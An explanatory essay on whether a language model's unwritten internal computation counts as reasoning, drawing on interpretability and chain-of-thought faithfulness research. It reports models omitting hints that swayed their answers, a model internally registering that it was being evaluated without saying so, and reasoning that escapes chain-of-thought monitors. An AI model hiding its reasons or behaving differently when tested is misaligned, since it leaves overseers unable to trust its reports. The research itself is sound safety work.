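# Whether a model's unprompted internal computation counts as part of its reasoning

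## What is being asked, and what happens inside a model before it answers?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which fragment should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Very little of the calculation shows in what the model writes. Researchers can now examine some of the rest, and parts of it look like steps of an inference, a plan, or a reaction to something a user mentioned. People disagree about whether this activity counts as part of the model's reasoning when nobody asked for it.

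Researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continued with "8". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes the technique they used to examine the steps in between, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an internal state disposes the model to say. Partway through the computation, the list included "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became "6". Deliberately changing an internal state in this way is called an intervention, and it tests whether the state affects the output.

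To get from webs to eight, the model evidently combined the facts that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs. That could count as reasoning, but nobody asked the model to work anything out, it wrote down no steps, and nothing in the experiment shows that it combined the facts on purpose, as a person does a sum.

### From the prompt to the next word

Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one of Anthropic's experiments, "crookedly" was split into pieces that included "ook" and "edly". Each token then becomes a list of numbers, which changes as it passes through a series of processing stages called layers. An activation is the list at one layer and one position in the text. A twelve-token prompt in a forty-layer model therefore produces 480 activations, each perhaps thousands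 of numbers long.

A typical layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the activation at "is" can include information from "animal" and "webs". A feedforward network then transforms the activation at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream, which is available to every later layer. At the last word of the spider prompt, the stream starts with little more than the identity of the word "is". Intermediate layers add a representation of "spider". By the final layer the stream holds a prediction, and multiplying by a fixed matrix turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, with "8" scoring highest.

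A forward pass is one run through all of a model's layers, and it produces one new token. As Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, the model adds that token to the text and processes the whole sequence in the next pass. An answer of a hundred tokens therefore takes a hundred passes.

Within a pass, information travels from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down. If a result first appears in layer 30, layer 5 cannot use it unless the model writes something out as a token, which then enters at the bottom on the next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough series of dependent steps in a transformer has to pass through written text at some point. They compare the text to working memory because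 it holds intermediate results for later steps to use.

A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before it gives an answer. Users can elicit one by asking a model to think aloud. Developers also train "reasoning models" to write long ones, mostly by rewarding the final answer rather than directly supervising the working. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the same research, distinguishes this written text from the activity that the lens picks up, such as the activity involving "spider", which stays in the model's activations and is not written out.

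A model can do a good deal of computation in a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through a step that people can read, such as a token. They measure length in elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, each of which depends on the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, given the longest text they accept, the upper bound ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest model to 11,662 in the largest. An operation is far smaller than a step of thought, but these bounds leave room for a two-step inference. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar measure to models whose weights are public and found that depth depends mostly on the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years.

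The activations can also hold far more information than the text. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that a token can carry about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers about 41,000, roughly 2,700 times as much. These are estimates of capacity, so they don't show how much of that space a model uses for anything that resembles thought.

The phrase "one run through the layers" is less precise for some newer designs, which send each token through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which applies its 22 layers twice before it produces a token, for 44 layer applications in all. In September 2026 Fortune (2026), following a story in The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops in a similar way and that part of its "chain of thought" is therefore not in natural language. OpenAI's chief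 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of looping, and put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka considered the looping highly likely but unconfirmed. Whether or not Astra loops, calling unwritten computation a "chain of thought" already assumes that it can be reasoning, because in the strict sense the term refers only to written working.

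### What "unprompted" can mean

People apply the word "unprompted" to a model's internal activity in three senses, and a claim that holds in one may fail in another.

Sometimes "unprompted" means that nobody asked the model to reason. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, uses "unprompted reasoning" in this sense to describe work by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wasn't trained to write chains of thought. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model's internal activity represented Texas before it answered "Austin". The prompt didn't ask for steps, but the task required identifying the state first, just as the question about legs required identifying the spider.

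"Unprompted" can also mean that the content goes beyond what the task called for. In a test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user reports having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and adds that all the pain is gone. The user's request comes later in the message, but at the word "is" in the remark about pain, the lens already lists "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When the dose is an ordinary 1,000 milligrams, it lists "safe" and "safely" at the same place. The user hasn't asked for a judgement about the dose, but noticing an overdose is arguably part of an assistant's job, in which case the task did call for the reaction. Whether the reaction counts as unprompted in this sense therefore depends on how broadly one defines the task. Similarly, Anthropic found "ERROR" in the internal activity of a model processing code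 with a bug that nobody had pointed out. Noticing the bug goes beyond the task if the user wanted a summary, but not if they wanted a review.

Finally, "unprompted" can mean that the model does not control the activity. The same paper describes a model that is told to copy out a sentence about a painting without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. The model copies the sentence perfectly, but "bridge" still appears in the readout. The instruction names the bridge, so this activity is prompted in the everyday sense, but the model does not control it.

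All of these senses differ from "unwritten". When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the same sentence, "orange" appeared in the readout but no fruit appeared in the text. That activity was unwritten, but the researchers had explicitly requested it.

### "Intentional", and a model's outlook

A second ambiguity is in the word "intentional", which in ordinary English means done on purpose. Philosophers also call a mental state "intentional" when it is about something, as a belief about Paris is, whether or not anyone formed it on purpose.

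One of Anthropic's experiments shows the difference between an activation being about something and a model producing it on purpose. The researchers told a model that someone might have planted a thought in it, and they inserted the pattern for "lightning" into its activations while it was processing a question. When the model answered, it reported a thought about lightning. If an activation can be about anything, this one was about lightning, but the model had not produced it on purpose, because the researchers put it there. Similarly, evidence that an internal state represents spiders is not evidence that the model meant to think of spiders. The dispute over unprompted activity concerns purpose, so it is safest to use "intentional" only to mean "done on purpose" and to use "about" for what a state represents.

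Purpose matters partly because people want to know a model's outlook as well as how it arrives at its answers. Its outlook is what it takes to be true, what it values and what it aims at. This is harder to establish than a step in a calculation. The readout "spider" shows that the model used the concept of a spider, but not what the model values. It can also be unclear whose outlook a readout reflects. Training teaches the network to speak as a character, the Assistant, but the network must also represent users and people in stories. "Grief" in a readout might be the Assistant's response to a bereaved user, or a representation of how the user feels.

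### Three answers

On the narrow answer, a model's reasoning is only what it states or deliberately works out. On this view, unless the model deliberately took the step through "spider", that step was part of the mechanism that produced "8", and the model did no reasoning.

Under the middle answer, unspoken content counts as part of a model's reasoning if it is accessible, meaning the model can report it on request and use it for many different tasks. Computation that doesn't use accessible content is automatic and, on this view, isn't reasoning.

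On the broad answer, any inference-like computation that produces the model's answer is reasoning, whether or not it is accessible. "Spider" counts because "8" depended on it, and it would still count if the model could not report it.

The narrow answer can include computation that is never written down. Anthropic's researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, and "nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers. A defender of the narrow answer could accept that as reasoning because the model was following an instruction to calculate, even though it wrote neither number. The broad answer still excludes some of what a network does, so it needs a way to distinguish inference from mere processing. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) suggests counting a hidden state only if it carries an intermediate commitment that bears on the task.

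Wang mainly addresses a different question, whether a model's answers come chiefly from the written text or from the hidden states, or whether extra computation helps in any form. Wang argues that the evidence favours the hidden states. Someone could accept this and still give the narrow answer by holding that most of what produces a model's answers is not reasoning. The field's usage does not settle the matter either. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* applies the word "reasoning" to multi-step inference carried out entirely in hidden states, as many researchers now do, but they may have adopted this usage for convenience.

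### What depends on the choice

The choice of answer first affects what can count as evidence of a model's beliefs and aims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained an activation verbalizer, a model that describes another model's activations in ordinary sentences. They used it in checking Claude Opus 4.6 before release and report cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated. "Believed" is a strong word to apply to activations, which are lists of numbers. Someone who gives the broad answer would naturally use it if they could show that the state affected what the model did. Someone who gives the middle answer would first want to know whether the model could have reported the suspicion and used it in other ways. On the narrow answer, the finding is only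 that an internal state associated with tests was active, and calling that state a belief requires further argument. Even on the broad answer, a state can be part of reasoning without being a belief, because people routinely reason from suppositions they do not believe.

The choice of answer also determines what a written chain of thought can leave out. Suppose that a model's activations register a scenario as a test, and that this changes the model's behaviour but is never mentioned in the chain of thought. On the broad answer, the text has omitted part of the model's reasoning. On the narrow answer, the text may record all of the reasoning and omit only a cause of the behaviour that was not one of the model's reasons. On the middle answer, it depends on whether the model had access to that information. An engineer who only wants to predict the model's behaviour can ignore the distinction,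 because the activations affect the behaviour whether or not they count as reasoning. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to accuse the model of hiding its reasons, because the accusation requires that the model had those reasons. Korbak and colleagues, who want developers to monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, warn that some relevant reasoning may never appear in the text. They assume that unwritten activity can be reasoning, which is the point on which the three answers differ.

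## Does the written chain of thought contain the model's reasoning?

The narrow answer is most plausible for problems that a model can't solve without writing. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no puzzles about the order of objects, such as three books on a shelf. Google's Gemma 2 9B got 65% right when it had to answer immediately and 90% when it could write out its working first. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used artificial puzzles in which no surface feature reveals the answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 18% without writing, which is about chance, and 51% with a written chain.

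The architecture helps explain the gain, because a long series of dependent steps has to go through the text. Anthropic also found that when models can write their steps down, they depend less on the internal content that the Jacobian lens picks up.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models work from what they have written. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. When they changed a number in a multistep arithmetic problem, Gemma 2 9B ended with a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. The model was evidently calculating from the written number, so such a chain contains part of the calculation itself. The same kind of change in GSM8K, a set of easier maths word problems, led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time.

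### Causing an answer and reporting its causes

Jia and Mu point out that their experiment shows only whether the text affects the answer. It leaves open whether the text describes what the model computed. Researchers call a chain of thought "faithful" when it matches the process that produced the answer, and a chain can affect the answer without being faithful. Suppose a model favours option B because the prompt mentions that a professor chose it. The model then writes three arguments for B, and those arguments determine its answer. The text helped cause the answer, but it leaves out why the model argued for B.

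*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how information in the prompt can reach the answer either through the chain of thought or directly. A chain can be necessary for the answer and still omit something in the prompt that affected the answer.

Under the narrow answer, the professor's opinion can count as a mere cause of the model's conclusion, so omissions of this kind are tolerable. A chain that had no effect on the conclusion would be a more serious problem, because the narrow answer would then count text as reasoning even though it played no part in reaching the conclusion. Experiments with hints mostly test for omissions, while experiments that read the answer from a model's activations early on test for text that has no effect on the conclusion.

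### Hints that go unmentioned

Doubts about the faithfulness of chains of thought go back at least to 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts that year, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The models changed their answers in response but never mentioned the features in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

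In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models leave such influences out. The DeepLearning.AI article *Reasoning for No Reason* describes the experiment. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a professor's opinion, and others supposedly came from unauthorised access to a system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, another model checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

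Both models date from early 2025, and newer tests have found a wide range of acknowledgement rates. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models with public weights and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by hint, with models acknowledging 79.4% of the hints that offered stolen information but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

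DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double Chen's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a looser standard and that the model itself may have changed. Even on the same responses, two automated methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. So no single percentage shows how faithful a model is in general, though every model in both studies failed to mention some hints that had changed its answer.

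Young also compared the chain with the final reply the user reads. A keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains and 28.6% of replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a short reply leaves out most of the working anyway. Still, because of the gap, a defender of the narrow answer has to specify which text counts as what the model "states".

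When a chain omits the hint, the activations may still carry it. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from activations alone, and used only chains that never mentioned the hint. At the end of the chain, the probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in two of three models. Accuracy was high at the start of the chain, fell close to chance in the middle and rose again towards the end. The probes could often recover the hint even when the model had not followed it, so this result alone doesn't show that the hint affected the answer.

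The researchers also trained probes to predict whether a hint would change the model's answer. Using only activations from before the first word of the chain of thought, the probes did about as well as a separate language model that had read the whole chain.

### Does leaving out a hint make a chain unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint experiments wrongly classify incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A transformer's computation is spread over many activations, and any readable account has to compress it. An account that leaves out one influence may still be accurate about the rest.

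One of their tests had models answer the same question many times. They argued that a model that omits the hint only for brevity should mention it in some of those chains. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it approached 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. The extra attempts made little difference for two less conspicuous kinds of hint. This evidence is weak because their automated judge was right only 36% of the time when it reported a mention, and it detected only 31% of actual mentions. Also, a model that mentions the hint in only one chain has still omitted it from the others.

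Their causal test is more persuasive. They first added the hint to the prompt but kept the chain the model had written without it, and measured how much the probability of the hinted answer rose. This is the direct effect. Then they removed the hint from the prompt but inserted the chain the model had written with the hint. Any change now had to come through the text, so this is the indirect effect. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero in every combination of the three small models and three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint. In some combinations it was larger than the direct effect. When a metadata tag in the prompt gave the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger.

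So a chain that never mentions a hint can still be one of the ways the hint changes the answer. This supports the narrow answer, because the written arguments helped change what the model chose. But the chain still isn't a full report, because a reader would see arguments for B and couldn't tell that they began with a professor's opinion.

### Answers that are readable before the chain begins

Cox and colleagues looked for the model's answer in its activations before it had written anything. Their prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at the final colon. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, *w*, in activation space. To predict the answer to a new question, their probe measures how closely that question's activation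 lines up with *w*.

They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Most scores were above 0.9. The results for Gemma 2 9B differ considerably between tasks. The last two columns cover runs in which the researchers replaced the chain either with three dots or with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

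| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | AUC before chain | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by faulty chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% | 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social behaviour | 90% | 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Judging sports statements | 78% | 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65% | 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The chain of thought seems nearly useless on anachronism questions, since the model is just as accurate without it and an early probe predicts the answer almost perfectly. The probe is least accurate on logical deduction, where writing out the chain helps most. Cox and colleagues conclude that models often determine their answer before the chain begins and construct the reasoning afterwards.

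Some of their own results suggest that "determine" is too strong. A faulty chain changed 70% of the answers about anachronisms, so the probe could not have been reading a settled decision. The probe predicted the answers about sports well, yet removing the chain changed more than half of them. Each of these percentages comes from only 50 examples. An early activation can predict the model's answer even if the model still depends on the chain to reach it.

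To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, the researchers added a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model was writing, a method called steering. This changed answers more often than adding equally large random vectors at right angles to *w*. In one case, steering towards "yes" led the model to write that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the steered answer. In other cases, the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. These cases suggest that *w* can affect the answer without acting through the written argument. But the researchers steered at every token, including those where the model gave its answer, so they acknowledge that steering may have partly changed the answer directly.

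It is also unclear what *w* represents. When Cox and colleagues translated the directions into words, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible". In their example sentence about a soldier speaking into an iPhone at Iwo Jima, an activation that represents something impossible is arguably a reason for the answer, which the model reached without writing anything down.

These were ordinary chat models, and the results for reasoning models are more mixed. In GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues found that early probes were much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and that steering hardly changed the answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. They could sometimes predict this choice before the chain began. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on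 the model and the test, and the chain often justified the reversed choice.

*Why2Speak* (2026) reports that a model choosing between acting and abstaining commits to its decision late in the chain of thought. Three-quarters of the way through the chain, probes on the activations predicted the decision with an AUC of at most 0.68, no better than a text-only method. At the end of the chain, the probes' AUC was 0.976. Early commitment is evidently common in some settings, but it isn't a general feature of models that write before they answer.

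### "Reasoning theater"

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three predictions of the final answer at each point in the chain of thought of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The first came from a probe on the model's activations so far. The second came from cutting the chain off and making the model answer immediately. The third came from a separate language model that read the text so far and judged whether it had settled on an answer.

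On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly call for recall, the first two methods predicted the final answer far better than the reader did at the start of the chain. In 215 of 522 chains from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe already predicted option B with high confidence, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

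On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods instead started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did, so a value near zero means the text kept pace with the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, which suggests that the text lagged somewhat behind the activations even on hard questions.

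Boppana and colleagues call the easy chains "performative". *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of them work, explains that they aren't accusing models of deception. Training mainly rewards a correct final answer, so it doesn't push a model to state an answer as soon as it has one.

Even "performative" may be the wrong word for some of these chains. People often check an answer they already have in mind before committing to it. The check is part of their reasoning if a different result would have changed their minds. On a question about Python, the probe on DeepSeek-R1 at first predicted an answer based on an old version of the language. At step 38 the text turned to the newer version, and the probe's prediction changed too. More generally, remarks such as "wait" or "aha" were about twice as common per step in chains where the probe was not confident throughout as in chains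 where it was. The experiment can identify chains in which the text changed nothing, but it can't show whether the text would have made a difference if the first answer had been wrong.

Han and colleagues suggest that a probe that appears to detect an early decision may sometimes be detecting the next word, because a model's activations just before it names a candidate answer must contain what it needs to produce that name. In their artificial puzzles, they trained probes on the activations immediately before a chain of thought named a wrong candidate. The probes predicted that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, when chance was 19%.

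This doesn't seem to explain the results on MMLU. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on those questions, a probe could read the model's final answer much more easily than the next option the model would mention. It could read the final answer even before the chain had mentioned any option. When the model got a question wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time, so the probe was tracking the model's own answer. Han and colleagues still caution that these results don't show when a model commits to an answer.

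### How much of the reasoning is in the text?

Nobody has measured what fraction of a model's reasoning its text contains. The closest figures show how much of the text a model can skip. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This cut the number of tokens by 68% on MMLU while keeping 97% of the original accuracy, and by 33% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. So for recall questions, at least two-thirds of the text usually contributes nothing to the answer, and even for hard science questions, about a third of it comes after the probe can already predict the answer.

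Whether a model needs the written text to reach its answer depends on the model as well as the task. Within MMLU, Jia and Mu's planted errors led Gemma 2 9B to a wrong answer 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts, which was a much harder subject for it. Across all of MMLU, the rate was 22.3% for Gemma and 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model on these tests. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in larger models. A model's successor may therefore be able to answer a problem before writing anything, even if the current model has to work it out in writing. All of these models are well behind the current frontier, so the range of questions that models can answer without the text has probably grown.

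Planting errors in a reasoning model's chain of thought is an imperfect test of whether it uses that text, because a model that corrects the errors can reach the right answer, just as one that ignores them can. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the errors Jia and Mu planted affected only 16.8% of answers from a small DeepSeek reasoning model, compared with 40.9% for Gemma. They attribute the lower rate to the DeepSeek model's habit of correcting itself. If they are right, the text still contributed to its answers, because the model used it to find the mistakes.

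For multistep arithmetic and long deductions, the chain contains most of the intermediate results, though not necessarily what led the model to choose each step. On questions where a hint or a user's opinion can sway the model, the chain may contain arguments that affect the answer but omit what prompted them. For simple recall and quick judgements, it contains little of what produced the answer, and at most a check on it. This last group is the hardest for the narrow answer to explain. Its defenders have to say either that the model answered without reasoning, despite writing several paragraphs that look like reasoning, or that those paragraphs are the reasoning, even though the model would have given the same answer without them.

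## Can a model reason without writing anything down?

A model that answers immediately may have worked the answer out inside the network, or it may have memorised it during training. Its behaviour often fits both explanations. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, built a score that compares how a model behaves under an ordinary prompt with how it behaves when told to reason step by step and when told not to. Before they corrected for output length, the score was often high even for factual questions and one-step sums, which need no chain of inference. To separate reasoning from memory, researchers must examine the computation itself or choose questions whose answers the model can't have memorised.

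### How an attribution graph traces a computation

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps that lead a model to one word of its output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that completed the sentence about Dallas with "Austin".

The individual units, or neurons, in a model's feedforward networks are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the feedforward networks using different units, called features. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas, and the researchers label it by looking at passages that activate it.

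*Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, calls the result a replacement model because the features replace the original feedforward networks. The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers add correction terms for each prompt to make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns. They can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. The features and the links between them form the graph. To make it readable, the researchers remove weak links and manually group features with related meanings.

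The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or add a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model does, and they can't explain why attention goes where it does. A chain of several steps in the graph may not exist in the original model, so the researchers give most weight to interventions that change the model's output. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, presents later replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

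### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then combine to produce "Austin".

The interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the push to name a capital did not, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the push to name a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

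Next, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the model's features for California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and added the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging almost any part of a network can make an answer wrong, but here the model gave the specific answer that follows from the new state, as it did when researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs.

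Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step route operated alongside a "shortcut", the kind of direct association a model could form by seeing similar sentences in training.

A medical example showed the same pattern but required the model to combine more evidence. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and the model had to name another symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances. Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't mention the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder, the other diagnosis its features represented.

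### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered 36 + 59 without writing any working. The graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer through features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit through a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

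When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that didn't have to match those explanations.

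This is a difficulty for the narrow answer. If the model's reasoning is what it states, then it reasoned by carrying the 1, but there is no sign that it did. A defender could reply that the model gave this explanation afterwards, so the explanation played no part in reaching 95. But then the model stated no reasoning when it answered, and the narrow answer implies that it added two numbers without reasoning.

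The feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model has features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, and it predicts that the volume appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model can also use such a sum as an intermediate result. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it represents the 9 internally and answers 27.

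### How many steps fit into one pass?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age when he died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Without writing out any steps, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

Newer models can manage longer chains of steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) reports tests from September 2026 in which researchers told Astra to give its answer as the first token. The system recorded no hidden reasoning tokens. Astra made no errors on a task that required up to ten successive look-ups, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles, Astra scored 92% and GPT-5.5 scored 28%.

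These tests come from *Think Fast* (2026), which measures a model's time horizon, or how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written working, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3 minutes. Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, a level the researchers had not expected until about the end of the decade. The figure is rough because many of the tasks were too easy for Astra. To get an estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. Without this assumption, the estimate for short answers was 2.5 hours. Astra's performance was also uneven. It scored only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a similar number puzzle.

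A horizon in minutes doesn't measure the number of reasoning steps. Redwood Research points out that a model can find a subtle detail in 200,000 words in a single pass, which would probably take a person well over an hour. It also acknowledges in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that some of the tasks test factual recall. The chain of ten look-ups is therefore better evidence of unwritten steps than the horizon.

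Redwood Research had projected that horizons for unwritten reasoning would double every nine months if architectures did not change much. Astra's horizon grew far faster. This could be because OpenAI built the model to loop through its layers, as Fortune reported, but better training could also explain it.

Smaller models are much more limited. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested models built to make decisions in one pass. Most of their errors were on problems that needed intermediate steps, and even the models with 27 billion parameters solved only 62–70% of those problems. Starting from a model that had already learned to reason in writing didn't help. One version with 9 billion parameters scored 90.1% across all the real-world problems either way, so the training in reasoning evidently made a difference only when the model could write.

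### Filler that improves answers

If models can compute without writing their steps down, even meaningless extra text might help by giving them more room to compute. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested this on 13 models. Each model had to answer without writing out any steps, either straight after the question or after a filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. Each prompt also included ten solved examples in the same format. The main tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations.

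The results for six of the models show how much the effect varied:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Nested arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
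| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on nested arithmetic. However, the researchers warn that this result may have been distorted because they could not insert the filler into the model's reply themselves. Filler still helps some of the newest models. In the September tests, 500 filler numbers raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 points, from 77.1%.

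Every filler token passes through all the layers, and the model can use the results when it answers. Filler therefore lets the model do more work in parallel, but it can't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps, because information never travels back down the layers.

It is less clear whether the model uses this room to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-235B's activations to predict the correct answer to a task about counting variables in code. The probes did better when the filler was animal names, which improved the model's answers considerably, than when it was Fibonacci numbers, which helped less. That fits the idea that the model was working on the problem during the filler. In one multiplication test, though, the filler still helped when the researchers prevented it from receiving any information from the question. The model can't have been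 using the filler to work on the problem in that test, and the benefit may have come from a change in how it distributed its attention.

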